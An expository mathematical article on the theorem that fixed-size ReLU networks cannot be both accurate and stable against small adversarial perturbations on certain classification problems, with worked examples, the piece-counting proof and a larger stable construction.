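# Accuracy and stability in neural networks of fixed architecture

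## What accuracy, stability and a fixed architecture mean

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. When used as a classifier, it takes an input such as a photograph or a medical scan and returns a label. Many networks label almost every ordinary image correctly but return a wrong label after a change too small for a person to see. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of this weakness to two groups. Biggio and colleagues studied it as a security problem, and Szegedy and colleagues, working independently on image classifiers, named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

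More than a decade of work has produced many partial solutions but no general one. One proposed explanation concerns network size. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, prove that for some problems a network whose size does not depend on the amount of data cannot be both accurate and resistant to small changes. They first stated the result in a 2021 preprint of the same title.

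### Networks, architecture and weights

The theorem concerns the simplest kind of classification, with two labels. A classification function

f: [0,1]^d → {0,1}

assigns a true label, 0 or 1, to every list of d numbers between 0 and 1. For an image, the d numbers might be the brightness of d pixels. A designer does not have f itself, only examples of it. The training set consists of r inputs x^1, …, x^r with their labels, and the designer uses it to adjust the network. The validation set consists of s further inputs with labels, held back to check how the network does on data that played no part in the adjustment. In the theorem both sets come at random from the same probability distribution.

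A ReLU network alternates two operations. An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a vector, Wx = Ax + b. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the function ρ(t) that returns t if t is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network applies it to each coordinate separately. A network with L layers has the form

φ(x) = W^L ρ( W^(L−1) ρ( … ρ( W^1 x ) … ) ).

The architecture is the number of layers and the number of units in each. The input has N_0 = d coordinates, the hidden layers have widths N_1, N_2 and so on, and the last layer has a single output. The weights are the entries of the layers' matrices and vectors. A designer chooses the architecture before training, and training then finds the weights. A network with two input coordinates and one hidden layer of three units has 13 weights. Each weight can take any real value, so even this small architecture can represent infinitely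 many functions. "Fixed" means that the choice of architecture does not depend on the amount of data, so someone who adds units whenever the training set grows is not using a fixed architecture.

The output φ(x) is a real number. An output of at least 1/2 counts as the label 1, and a lower output counts as the label 0.

### Accuracy and stability

Accuracy is the share of unperturbed examples that a classifier labels correctly. A perturbation is a vector η added to an input, and a norm measures its size. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ norm, written ‖η‖∞, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. A perturbation of ℓ∞ size 0.03 can change every pixel of an image by up to 3% of the brightness range. The main alternative is the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length. The perturbation radius ε is the largest size allowed.

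A classifier is stable at an example, with radius ε, if it keeps the correct label under every perturbation smaller than ε. Robust accuracy is the share of examples labelled correctly under every allowed perturbation. It equals ordinary accuracy at radius zero and cannot rise as the radius grows. Most of the literature calls stability "robustness", but *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) and some other papers use "astuteness" when the label must be both correct and unchanging. Many definitions of robustness require only that the label stay the same, so a classifier can satisfy them even when its label is wrong.

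A small example shows that a classifier can be accurate on its data and still be very unstable. Suppose each input has two coordinates, x_1 and x_2, and the true label depends only on x_1. The label is 1 when x_1 is below 0.3 or between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0 otherwise. In four data points, x_2 happens to match the label, but on a very small scale. The classifier φ(x) = ρ(1000·x_2), a small version of a network that Bastounis and colleagues use in their proof, ignores x_1 and magnifies x_2.

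| Data point | True label | Output of φ | Output after x_2 moves by 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.001) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| (0.4, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| (0.6, 0.001) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Its accuracy on these points is 100%. Its robust accuracy at radius 0.001 is zero, because shifting the second coordinate by 0.0006 moves every output to the wrong side of 1/2 without changing the true labels. The second coordinate is an unstable feature, one that predicts the label but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse.

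For an example with four points, one line of algebra gives the exact robust accuracy. For a realistic network, computing it exactly is impractical, because deciding whether a ReLU network is stable at a given point is NP-complete, and known methods for such problems become too slow as the network grows. Researchers therefore look for upper and lower bounds. An attack is a search for a harmful perturbation. Finding one proves that the network is unstable at that point, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is stable, so attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below some size can change the label, so certificates give a lower bound.

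### Separation and the true label

A classifier can't be stable at every possible input unless it gives them all the same label. Any other classifier has a boundary, and a tiny change to an input next to it can change the label. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) makes this point and requires stability only around examples that the data distribution produces.

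Even there, the data limit the radius. Separation is the smallest distance between examples with different labels, which is 0.2 in the table. The input halfway between (0.2, 0.001) and (0.4, 0) lies 0.1 from both, so with a radius above 0.1 a classifier would have to give it both labels. No classifier can achieve a radius larger than half the separation at every point. For the standard image collections, this limit is fairly high compared with the radii used in experiments. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured a separation of 0.212 in the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where experiments typically use a radius of 0.031. Rarer images outside this sample could lie closer together.

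Separation between the examples is still not quite enough, because the true label may change in the gap between them. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels. They also examined a digit classifier that was certified on 87% of test images, meaning that no ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.4 could change its correct answer on those images. They then made altered digits within that radius. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the digits altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate was valid, but the radius was large enough for an alteration to change the digit people saw, and the classifier was then wrong to keep the old label.

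So stability is a reasonable demand only where the true label does not change within the radius. Bastounis and colleagues build this condition into their theorem, where the data points lie at least 2δ apart and f is constant within δ of each. The condition also makes two definitions of error agree. Some authors compare the classifier's answer with the label of the original input, while others, such as Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, compare it with the true label of the perturbed input.

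### Ordinary and adversarial training

A loss L is a number that measures how far an output lies from the right answer, for example the square of the difference. Write θ for all the weights together and φ_θ for the network that they produce. Ordinary training tries to solve

minimise over θ: the average over j of L( φ_θ(x^j), f(x^j) ).

The goal is to find a setting of the weights that gives the smallest average loss on the training examples. The formula measures loss only at the training points, not at nearby points. The magnifying classifier in the table has a loss of exactly zero, so it is perfect by this standard.

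Adversarial training replaces each example by its worst perturbation. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, applied to a training set, it reads

minimise over θ: the average over j of the maximum, over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε, of L( φ_θ(x^j + η), f(x^j) ).

The inner maximum is an attack that holds the weights fixed and searches for the allowed change to the input that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the defence, which chooses weights that keep the loss small even after that change. In practice, a program approximates the maximum by repeatedly taking small steps that raise the loss, pulling the input back whenever it leaves the allowed region. This search may miss the worst perturbation, so adversarial training does not guarantee stability, as Brau and colleagues stress.

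Both formulas search over the weights. Neither changes the architecture.

### Smoothness as a guarantee

One way to get a guarantee is to limit how steep the network can be. The Lipschitz constant of φ is the smallest number K such that

|φ(x) − φ(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖∞ for all inputs x and x′.

The Lipschitz constant K of a network φ is the largest factor by which φ can stretch the distance between two inputs, and a small K means a smooth function. The margin m is the distance from φ(x) to the threshold 1/2. A perturbation of size ε moves the output by at most Kε, so if ε is smaller than m/K, the output cannot reach the threshold and the label stays the same.

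For the magnifying classifier m is 0.5 and K is 1000, which guarantees a radius of 0.0005. Compare a network with three hidden units that uses the first coordinate:

ψ(x) = 2 − 5ρ(x_1) + 10ρ(x_1 − 0.4) − 10ρ(x_1 − 0.6).

It also outputs 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the four data points, with the same margin of 0.5. But its graph rises or falls with a slope of 5 everywhere, so its guaranteed radius is 0.5/5 = 0.1, the most that the separation permits. A large margin alone does not guarantee a large radius. Multiplying all the weights of the last layer by ten spreads the scores further apart, but it also multiplies the Lipschitz constant by ten.

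With more than two labels, a network gives each label a score, and the margin is the gap between the best score and the runner-up. A perturbation of size ε can lower the best score by up to Kε and raise the runner-up by up to Kε, so the safe radius in the ℓ∞ norm is the margin divided by 2K. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the version for the ℓ2 norm, with √2 in place of 2. A large constant does not prove instability, because a network may be steep far from the data and stable near them. The constant is also hard to compute, and the quick method, which combines bounds for the separate layers, can greatly overestimate it. In one ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues got a bound about 40 times the steepest slope they could find.

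Any two separated classes can be labelled accurately and stably by a smooth classifier. If the classes lie at least 2r apart, Yang and colleagues take the distance from x to the nearest point of class 0, subtract the distance to the nearest point of class 1, and divide by 2r. The result is at least 1 on class 1 and at most −1 on class 0, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r. Its sign therefore gives the correct label under every perturbation smaller than r. This construction does not establish how large a network would have to be to compute the classifier, or whether training would find it.

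### Four possible causes of failure

Bubeck and colleagues listed four reasons why every known classifier might be vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm. They did not include network size, though *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) credits Nakkiran with a theoretical model in which the classifier's complexity is the obstacle. Combining the last two reasons, which both concern algorithms, and adding network size gives four causes that call for different remedies.

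The architecture may be too small. A network with a single hidden unit can match the table, as the magnifying classifier does. But along the line x_2 = 0, its output can only rise or only fall as x_1 grows, so it crosses 1/2 at most once, while the true labels there go 1, 0, 1, 0. No weights make it both accurate and stable at a radius above 0.001, and only adding units can fix this. Mądry and colleagues reported early experimental signs of a similar limit, finding that networks needed much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to label clean images. However, their smaller networks may have had good weights that training did not find.

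The training method would then have missed a good network. The architecture with three hidden units contains ψ, but it can also reproduce the magnifying classifier by setting most of its weights to zero. Both have zero ordinary loss on the four points, and the formula for ordinary training does not favour the stable one. The remedy is a different loss or a better algorithm, if one exists.

There may be too little data. The first two rows of the table, for example, are not enough to work out the labels beyond x_1 = 0.5. Learning a stable classifier can also take more examples than learning an accurate one. Bubeck and colleagues describe a model by Schmidt and colleagues, with two clouds of points in d dimensions, where one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier but a stable one takes on the order of √d examples.

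Finally, there may be no classifier that is both accurate and stable on the data, because the classes overlap or lie closer together than the radius requires. In that case, more units, better training and more examples cannot help. It is hard to tell how often this happens with real images. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) concludes that the limit depends on the data distribution, the strength of the attack and the norm, and that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images.

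The fixed-architecture theorem is about the first cause. According to the theorem, for certain classification problems, once there are enough data points for a given ReLU architecture, every network of that architecture will very probably mislabel some of the points or do so after an arbitrarily small perturbation of them. By the same theorem, a larger ReLU network labels the same points correctly and is stable around each.

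## A problem on which every network of a given size fails

Bastounis and colleagues prove the fixed-architecture theorem, Theorem 2.2 in their article, by constructing a family of labelling problems. In each problem, the true label depends on one coordinate of the input and alternates between 0 and 1 infinitely often. A second, very small coordinate happens to match the label on all the data. A small network can label every data point correctly by using the second coordinate, but it has too few units to follow the alternation in the first. It therefore fails when a perturbation removes the second coordinate.

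### The theorem

Let the number of input coordinates d be at least 2. There are a constant C > 0, an uncountable family of classification functions f and, for each f, each norm and each radius ε > 0, an uncountable family of probability distributions D on the inputs with the following property. Choose any f and D from these families, any ReLU architecture with at least one hidden layer and hidden widths N_1, …, N_(L−1), any p between 0 and 1, and any positive whole numbers q, r and s with

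r + s ≥ C · max{ p^(−3), q^(3/2) · [(N_1 + 1) ⋯ (N_(L−1) + 1)]^(3/2) }.

Draw r training points and s validation points independently from D, and write τ for the distance (p / (C · max(r, s)))^4. Then, with probability greater than 1 − p, all of the following hold:

- (i) Within the training set and within the validation set, different points lie at least 2τ apart in the ℓ∞ norm, and f is constant within τ of each point. For every loss that is zero exactly when the outputs equal the labels, some network of the chosen architecture minimises the training loss and equals f at every training and validation point.
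- (ii) For every network φ of the chosen architecture and every monotone function g, there are at least q points in the combined data and uncountably many perturbations η such that |g(φ(x + η)) − f(x + η)| ≥ 1/2 at each of these points x. Every such η is smaller than ε and changes at most two coordinates.
- (iii) Some other ReLU network ψ equals f at every input within τ of a training or validation point.

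With probability greater than 1 − p over the sample of r + s points, every network with this architecture gives a wrong answer at or very near at least q of the points. The function g is the final step that turns the network's output into a label or a probability. It can be any monotonic function, whether a threshold or a smooth curve, and part (ii) shows that no such function removes the instability.

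The condition on r + s depends on the architecture only through the product (N_1 + 1) ⋯ (N_(L−1) + 1), which is 101 for one hidden layer of 100 units and 10,201 for two such layers. The proof shows that this product limits how often the network's answer can change along a line. If the architecture and p are fixed while the data grow, the largest q that the condition allows grows as the two-thirds power of r + s. The guaranteed number of failures therefore rises without limit but becomes a smaller fraction of the draws.

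The function f and the distribution D are chosen before the architecture, so every architecture fails on the same problem once there are enough data. A designer who knows f and D exactly and picks the widths to suit them only raises the number of points needed for failure. The weights are chosen last, after the data. With probability above 1 − p, every setting of the weights fails on the sample drawn, including settings that a designer picks after looking at all r + s points and their labels.

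However, the radius ε is fixed before the distribution is chosen. It can be arbitrarily small, but each ε has its own distributions, in which the second coordinate is scaled to match ε. On any one of these distributions, a network may well withstand perturbations much smaller than ε.

The journal abstract limits the claim to ReLU networks. The abstract of the 2021 preprint applied it to neural networks in general, although the preprint's proof was also about ReLU networks.

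### Labels that alternate forever

To find the true label of an input, divide a number a by the first coordinate x_1 and round up to a whole number. The label is 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even:

f_a(x) = 1 if ⌈a/x_1⌉ is odd, and 0 otherwise.

At x_1 = 0, where the division is undefined, the label is 0. With a = 1, the label is 0 for x_1 between 1/2 and 1, then 1 between 1/3 and 1/2, then 0 between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on. Band number k runs from a/(k+1) to a/k. There are infinitely many bands, and they become narrower as x_1 approaches 0.

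The distribution D puts one data point in each band. Point number k is

x^k = ( a/(k+1−κ), 0, 0, …, 0 ) for odd k,

x^k = ( a/(k+1−κ), δ, 0, …, 0 ) for even k.

The number κ lies between 1/4 and 3/4 and sets the position of the point inside its band. From here on, δ is the size of the second coordinate. For the ℓ∞ norm, the proof uses δ = ε/2, half the permitted perturbation. Varying a between 1/2 and 1 gives the family of functions in the theorem, and varying κ gives the family of distributions.

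With a = 1 and κ = 1/2, the first six points are as follows.

| k | x_1 | x_2 | True label | Band of x_1 | Distance to nearest edge of band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 to 1 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.400 | δ | 1 | 0.333 to 0.500 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 to 0.333 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.222 | δ | 1 | 0.200 to 0.250 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.182 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 to 0.200 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.154 | δ | 1 | 0.143 to 0.167 | 0.011 |

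Odd-numbered points have label 0 and even-numbered points have label 1. Stability is a reasonable demand here because, as the last column shows, moving x_1 by less than 0.011 changes none of the six true labels. Moving x_2 never changes a true label, because f_a ignores it. Bastounis and colleagues prove a safe distance of 1/((4K+3)(4K+4)) for the first K points, whatever the values of a and κ. For six points this is 1/756, or about 0.0013, which is well below the 0.011 in this example.

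The second coordinate is δ exactly when the label is 1. The single-unit magnifying classifier from the previous section, now written as

φ(x) = ρ(x_2/δ),

therefore outputs 1 at every even point and 0 at every odd point. It is correct on all infinitely many points of the distribution, and so on every training and validation set that anyone could draw from it. Wider architectures contain it too, and deeper ones can pass the value of the first unit along unchanged. Every architecture with a hidden layer thus contains a network that has zero training loss and perfect accuracy, as part (i) requires. Part (i) does not promise that training will find this network, or that every network with zero training loss will do equally well on the validation set.

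Subtracting δ from the second coordinate makes this network fail at points 2, 4 and 6. But a network of the same size with other weights might not use x_2, or might combine it with x_1 in a clever way, and the proof has to show that every such network fails.

### Counting linear pieces

Each data point has a shadow, which is the input with the same x_1 and zeros in every other coordinate. An odd point is its own shadow. An even point lies at distance δ from its shadow, and subtracting δ from x_2 moves it there. All the shadows lie on one straight line, and their true labels alternate along it. The proof is based on how a network behaves on this line.

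In a network with one hidden layer of N_1 units, each hidden unit computes ρ(w·x_1 + b) on the line for some numbers w and b, because only x_1 varies there. Since w·x_1 + b changes sign at most once, the unit has at most one breakpoint, with zero on one side and an affine function on the other. The N_1 units therefore have at most N_1 breakpoints, which cut the line into at most N_1 + 1 intervals. No unit switches on or off within an interval, so every weighted sum of the units is affine there, and each interval is a linear piece. For example, the network ψ in the previous section has three hidden units with breakpoints at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, so it has four pieces.

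Now add a second hidden layer of N_2 units. Within any piece of the first layer, each of the new units receives an affine function of x_1, which again changes sign at most once. The new units therefore cut the piece into at most N_2 + 1 smaller ones. The same happens at each further layer, so the bounds multiply, and the whole network has at most

P = (N_1 + 1)(N_2 + 1) ⋯ (N_(L−1) + 1)

linear pieces along the line. The final layer applies no ReLU and adds no breakpoints.

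On a single piece the output only rises, only falls or stays constant, so it crosses the threshold of 1/2 at most once. Because the output is continuous, it cannot jump between pieces, so the network's label changes at most P times along the whole line. Labelling n alternating points correctly takes n − 1 changes, so a network can label all of them correctly only if n is at most P + 1.

With three hidden units, P is 4, and the network can label at most five alternating points correctly. Six shadows alternate, so the network mislabels at least one of them, whatever its 13 weights are. If the mislabeled shadow belongs to an odd point, it is itself a data point, so the network is inaccurate. If it belongs to an even point, the network gives a wrong label after a perturbation of size δ, so it is unstable.

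A network that uses its three units well still has to fail in one of these ways. Consider

χ(x) = 6.5 − 60ρ(x_1 − 0.22) + 50ρ(x_1 − 0.29) − 30ρ(0.4 − x_1 − x_2/(10δ)).

| k | True label | Output of χ at the data point | Output of χ at its shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | −1.47 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.03 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.12 | −0.88 |

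The output is on the correct side of 1/2 at all six data points and at the first five shadows. The four linear pieces rise, fall, rise and fall as x_1 increases, which is enough for the alternation from point 5 to point 1 but leaves no piece for point 6. The data point there gets the right label only because x_2 raises the output. Removing the term x_2/(10δ) from the formula would make the network ignore the unstable feature, but the output at each data point would then equal the output at its shadow, and χ would mislabel point 6 even without a perturbation.

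Telgarsky (2015) used the counting argument before the theorem, in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, to show that deep networks can do things that shallow ones of moderate width cannot. His problem has 2^k evenly spaced points on a line with alternating labels. Adding two piecewise affine functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while composing them can multiply those numbers. A network with l layers of at most m ReLU units each therefore has at most (2m)^l pieces, a slightly looser bound than P. A network with 2k layers of two units each can label every point correctly. For about a million points (k = 20), that network has 40 layers, while any network with two layers of up to 181 units each gets at least a sixth of the points wrong.

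Such a deep network works by folding. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* describes the construction using a hat function, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second.

Two ReLU units can compute the hat function. The 2024 textbook shows that applying this function n times in succession gives a sawtooth with 2^n pieces, using n hidden layers of two units each. The bound P for that architecture is 3^n, which overestimates the count, but the number of pieces does grow exponentially with depth. Networks with typical weights have far fewer pieces than P allows. The textbook's example with five hidden layers of five units and random weights has 110 linear regions, while P allows 7,776 pieces along a single line.

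In Telgarsky's problem, a network that is too small is inaccurate. Bastounis and colleagues add the second coordinate, so even the smallest network can be accurate, but having too few pieces makes it unstable. They also replace the separate problem for each k with a single infinite sequence of points, so one distribution is enough to make every architecture fail.

### From six points to a random sample

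The argument so far requires the six points to be in the data. In the theorem, the data are drawn at random, and the distribution has to produce many different points with alternating labels. Bastounis and colleagues give points 2j − 1 and 2j the same probability, proportional to j^(−3/2). Points 1 and 2 then each have a probability of about 19%, points 3 and 4 about 6.8%, and points 5 and 6 about 3.7%.

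The exponent determines how many different points a sample contains. In n draws, pair j appears about n·j^(−3/2) times, up to a constant factor. This count stays above one until j reaches roughly n^(2/3), so r + s draws contain on the order of (r + s)^(2/3) different points. A million draws contain, on average, points from more than 3,000 pairs. If each probability were half the one before, a million draws would contain only about twenty different points, and a network of modest size could fit the alternation among them.

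If the decline were slower, the sample could extend too far along the sequence, where the bands are narrow and the points have very little separation. With the exponent 3/2, the highest number of any point in the sample is very probably at most a constant times (max(r, s)/p)^2. The width of band k shrinks as 1/k^2, and squaring the bound on k gives the fourth power in τ.

A random sample also has gaps, so neighbouring points in it may carry the same label. The label still changes often, because the two points in each pair are equally probable. If both are in the sample, the label changes between them, and if only one is, it is equally likely to be the odd or the even one. Among n different sampled points, the label therefore changes more than n/5 times with probability at least 1 − e^(−n/100).

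The proof requires 6qP alternating points. Since the sample contains about (r + s)^(2/3) different points and the label changes in at least a fifth of the steps between them, r + s must be of order (qP)^(3/2), which is the second term in the theorem's condition. The first term, p^(−3), arises because the chance of drawing too few different points falls only as (r + s)^(−1/3).

The inequalities in the proof are loose and make the constant C about four million. For three hidden units, q = 1 and p = 0.05, the condition therefore requires about 32 billion draws. Failure can begin with far fewer. A sample of just 100 draws has a probability of at least 95% of containing all six points of the table, and every network with three hidden units fails on those six.

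### One perturbation for many points

Part (ii) claims that the same perturbation η makes the network fail at all q points. The argument starts with 6qP alternating shadows. The network has at most P pieces on the line, so some piece contains at least 6q consecutive shadows. On that piece the network's label changes at most once, so the shadows form at most two runs with a constant answer. The true labels alternate within each run, so about half of the answers are wrong. Allowing for the ends of the runs, the network mislabels at least 3q − 1 shadows, which is always at least 2q.

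If the network is accurate on the data, none of the mislabelled shadows belongs to an odd point, because odd points are their own shadows. They all belong to even points, and the same vector, (0, −δ, 0, …, 0), moves every even point to its shadow, so this one perturbation makes the network fail at 2q or more points. If the network is not accurate, the mislabelled shadows may belong to points of both kinds, but at least q of them belong to points of the same kind, which is why the theorem guarantees only q.

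The proof obtains uncountably many perturbations by sliding all the shadows along the line by an amount ω, small enough that the true labels do not change, and repeating the count. There are uncountably many such values of ω but only finitely many sets of points that could fail, so uncountably many values must share the same set. Each of them gives a perturbation (ω, −δ, 0, …, 0) or (ω, 0, …, 0), which changes at most two coordinates.

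Experiments had already shown that a single perturbation can work on many inputs. Bastounis and colleagues credit Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, who created the DeepFool program, with first finding such perturbations in trained networks.

### Why adversarial training cannot escape

The counting argument uses only the number of units in each layer, so it holds however the weights were chosen. Adversarial training may produce different weights, but it keeps the architecture, so part (ii) applies to any network it returns. The same is true of penalizing large weights and of training until the loss reaches zero. On the six points, no training method can give a network with three hidden units a robust accuracy above 5/6 at radius δ.

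The six points show that adversarial training could increase stability without reducing accuracy. Bastounis and colleagues' conclusion that it will reduce performance if it increases stability is therefore too strong as a general statement. Let δ = 0.001 and allow perturbations up to δ in the ℓ∞ norm. The single-unit network ρ(x_2/δ) is accurate on all six points but stable at none. The network χ is also accurate on all six and is stable at points 1, 2 and 4. Adversarial training could move from the first network to χ, raising robust accuracy from zero to one half without losing any accuracy. The theorem does rule out a network of this size that is right at every point and stays right under the perturbation.

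More training data do not help either, because the condition concerns only the sum r + s. With a single validation point and a very large training set, at least q − 1 of the q failing points are training examples. The network can fit these examples exactly and still give wrong answers right next to them. The failure is not due to a lack of information about the labels, since in the example even someone who knew the formula for f_a could not represent it with three hidden units.

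### Comparison with the no-free-lunch theorem

According to the classical no-free-lunch theorem, a well-known impossibility result in learning theory, every learning algorithm fails on some combination of classification function and distribution. The combination depends on the algorithm, so another algorithm may do very well on it.

Bastounis and colleagues instead fix the problem first, and it defeats every algorithm that returns a network of the chosen architecture, once there are enough data. The no-free-lunch theorem also describes a different kind of failure, in which an algorithm with few training examples labels new inputs badly. In Theorem 2.2, a network can label all the validation points correctly, even when they greatly outnumber the training points, and fail only after a perturbation.

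They describe their result as much stronger, which is fair about the order of the choices. But Theorem 2.2 applies only to ReLU networks of fixed architecture, while the no-free-lunch theorem applies to every learning algorithm, including those that add units as data arrive and those that use no neural network. They also point out that uncountably many functions and distributions have the property, while the no-free-lunch theorem gives one of each. This adds less than it seems to, because the functions differ only in the value of a, which stretches the same pattern of bands, and for a given radius and norm the distributions differ only in κ, which shifts the points within the bands.

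## The larger network that succeeds, and what the theorem assumes

According to part (iii) of the theorem, a larger ReLU network labels the same data correctly and stays correct near each point. Bastounis and colleagues prove this by building the network by hand. It has one hidden layer and reads only the first coordinate, x_1.

### A network made of trapezoids

The building block is a function of x_1 shaped like a trapezoid. It rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, stays at 1 around one even-numbered point and falls back to 0. The shape has four corners, and each corner takes one ReLU unit. For point 2 in the table of six points, where x_1 is 0.400, the block can be

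T(x) = [ ρ(0.657 − x_1) − ρ(0.410 − x_1) ] / 0.247 − [ ρ(0.390 − x_1) − ρ(0.296 − x_1) ] / 0.094.

When x_1 is above 0.657, all four units output zero. As x_1 falls from 0.657 to 0.410, only the first unit is active, and T rises from 0 to 1. Between 0.410 and 0.390, the second unit cancels the first unit's growth, so T stays at 1. From 0.390 to 0.296, the third unit brings T back down to 0, and below 0.296 the fourth unit keeps it there. So T is 1 whenever x_1 is within 0.01 of its value at point 2, and 0 whenever x_1 is within 0.01 of its value at any of the other five points.

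The points with label 1 are 2, 4 and 6. Summing one trapezoid for each gives a network with 12 hidden units that outputs exactly the true label within 0.01 of each of the six positions. The network has no term in x_2, so changing that coordinate does not affect its output.

For K alternating points, the construction needs K/2 trapezoids, or 2K units. This is not very wasteful, because a single hidden layer needs at least K − 2 units by the piece count from the previous section. A one-layer network that ignores x_2 must therefore grow in proportion to K.

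The network is stable at every data point, but its Lipschitz constant is very large. Its slope between points 5 and 6 is about 125, and the required slope grows roughly as the square of the point's number.

The proof uses the exact values of a and κ, which no designer has. These values fix the true labels and the positions of all the points, and the proof uses them to place trapezoids over the first K points of the distribution. K is C·(max(r, s)/p)^2 rounded up, which is large enough that these points include every training and validation point with high probability.

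A direct calculation from the points' probabilities shows that a million training draws contain about 17,800 different points on average, and that about 1.2% of new draws are points the training set lacks. Trapezoids for the training points alone would take about 36,000 units, but they would not reliably give the right label at a missing point, because its neighbours may carry either label. So the existence of the stable network does not show that anyone could learn it from the training data.

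The construction also achieves more than part (iii) states. The theorem promises correct labels within a distance τ of each data point, and under its own condition on the amount of data τ is always below 10^(−51). For any δ larger than 2τ, a network with two hidden units meets that standard too:

[ ρ(x_2 − τ) − ρ(x_2 − δ + τ) ] / (δ − 2τ).

A network that outputs 0 when x_2 is at most τ and 1 when x_2 is at least δ − τ equals the true label everywhere within τ of the data. It still depends entirely on the unstable feature, x_2, and fails when x_2 moves by δ. The trapezoid network is unaffected by that change because it ignores x_2. This property appears in the proof but not in the statement of the theorem.

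### How much of the data a fixed network must lose

The same trapezoids show how little a fixed network has to lose on this problem. Take enough of them for the first 5,000 points, which needs 10,000 units, and add two more units in the combination

ρ(u + x_2/δ) − ρ(u), where u = M·(b − x_1).

The number b lies just above the position of point 5,001, and M is a large constant. At the first 5,000 points, u is so negative that both extra units output zero, and the trapezoids determine the label. From point 5,001 on, u is positive and the difference equals x_2/δ, which is the correct label at every unperturbed data point.

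This network of 10,002 units is correct at all of the infinitely many data points. It is also stable at the first 5,000 of them, against changes of up to ε in x_2 and of up to 2.5 × 10^(−9) in x_1. These points account for 98.5% of the probability, so a fixed architecture can have an accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 98.5% against these perturbations, however large the data set. The number of different points at which the network is unstable grows without limit as the data set grows, as the theorem implies, but those points account for only 1.5% of the probability.

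This can be deduced from the article's own distribution, and it limits what "unstable" means in part (ii), which sets no minimum share of the data that must fail.

### Labels that keep their distance

The theorem's problem is also unusual in that inputs with opposite true labels come arbitrarily close together as x_1 approaches 0. Bastounis and colleagues guarantee a minimum distance from each data point to the nearest input with the other true label. This minimum falls from 1/756 for the first six points to about 6 × 10^(−8) for the first thousand.

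Large samples reach much further along the sequence. Half of all samples of a million draws include a point beyond number 2.4 trillion, where the bands are less than 2 × 10^(−25) wide, too narrow for any physical measurement of x_1 to tell apart.

The clearance shrinks, but the separation between the data points does not, because every even point differs from every odd point by δ in the second coordinate.

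Suppose instead that every point the distribution can produce has a clearance of at least c, where c is larger than the radius ε at which the classifier should be stable. Then one sufficiently large ReLU network is accurate and stable no matter how much data arrives. The argument combines the distance-based classifier from the first section with the universal approximation theorem, by which large enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded closed region as closely as desired. One hidden layer is enough if its width is unrestricted, as Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2019) recall in *Unfavorable structural properties of the set of neural networks with fixed architecture*.

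Two points with opposite labels must then lie at least 2c apart. Let D_0(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible point with label 0, let D_1(x) be the distance to the nearest with label 1, and set

h(x) = 1/2 + ( D_0(x) − D_1(x) ) / 4c.

If a point with label 1 is perturbed by less than ε, its distance to class 1 is below ε and its distance to class 0 is above 2c − ε, so h is greater than 1/2 + m, where m = (c − ε)/2c. By the same calculation, h is less than 1/2 − m at a point with label 0 perturbed by less than ε. Because h is continuous, some ReLU network stays within m of it on the whole input cube. That network's output is on the correct side of 1/2 for every point that the distribution can produce, under every perturbation smaller than ε.

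The width of this network need not depend on the labels. Every such h has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(2c), so its values on a fine enough grid, rounded to a fine enough scale, determine it to within any chosen tolerance. There are only finitely many possible tables of these rounded values, so the largest width that any of them requires gives a single architecture that depends only on d, c and ε.

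Bastounis and colleagues point out that the universal approximation theorem applies to any finite set of labelled points, so a suitable network exists for every sample. For their distribution, the network has to keep getting larger as the sample grows, but a fixed clearance would put a limit on its size.

For inputs on a line, a fixed clearance requires only a small network. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 8/255, the usual radius for CIFAR-10, then points with opposite labels must be more than 16/255 apart, so at most 16 alternating groups fit. At most eight of these groups carry the label 1, and one trapezoid covers each. A single hidden layer of 32 units is therefore enough for every such problem, however many points the data contain.

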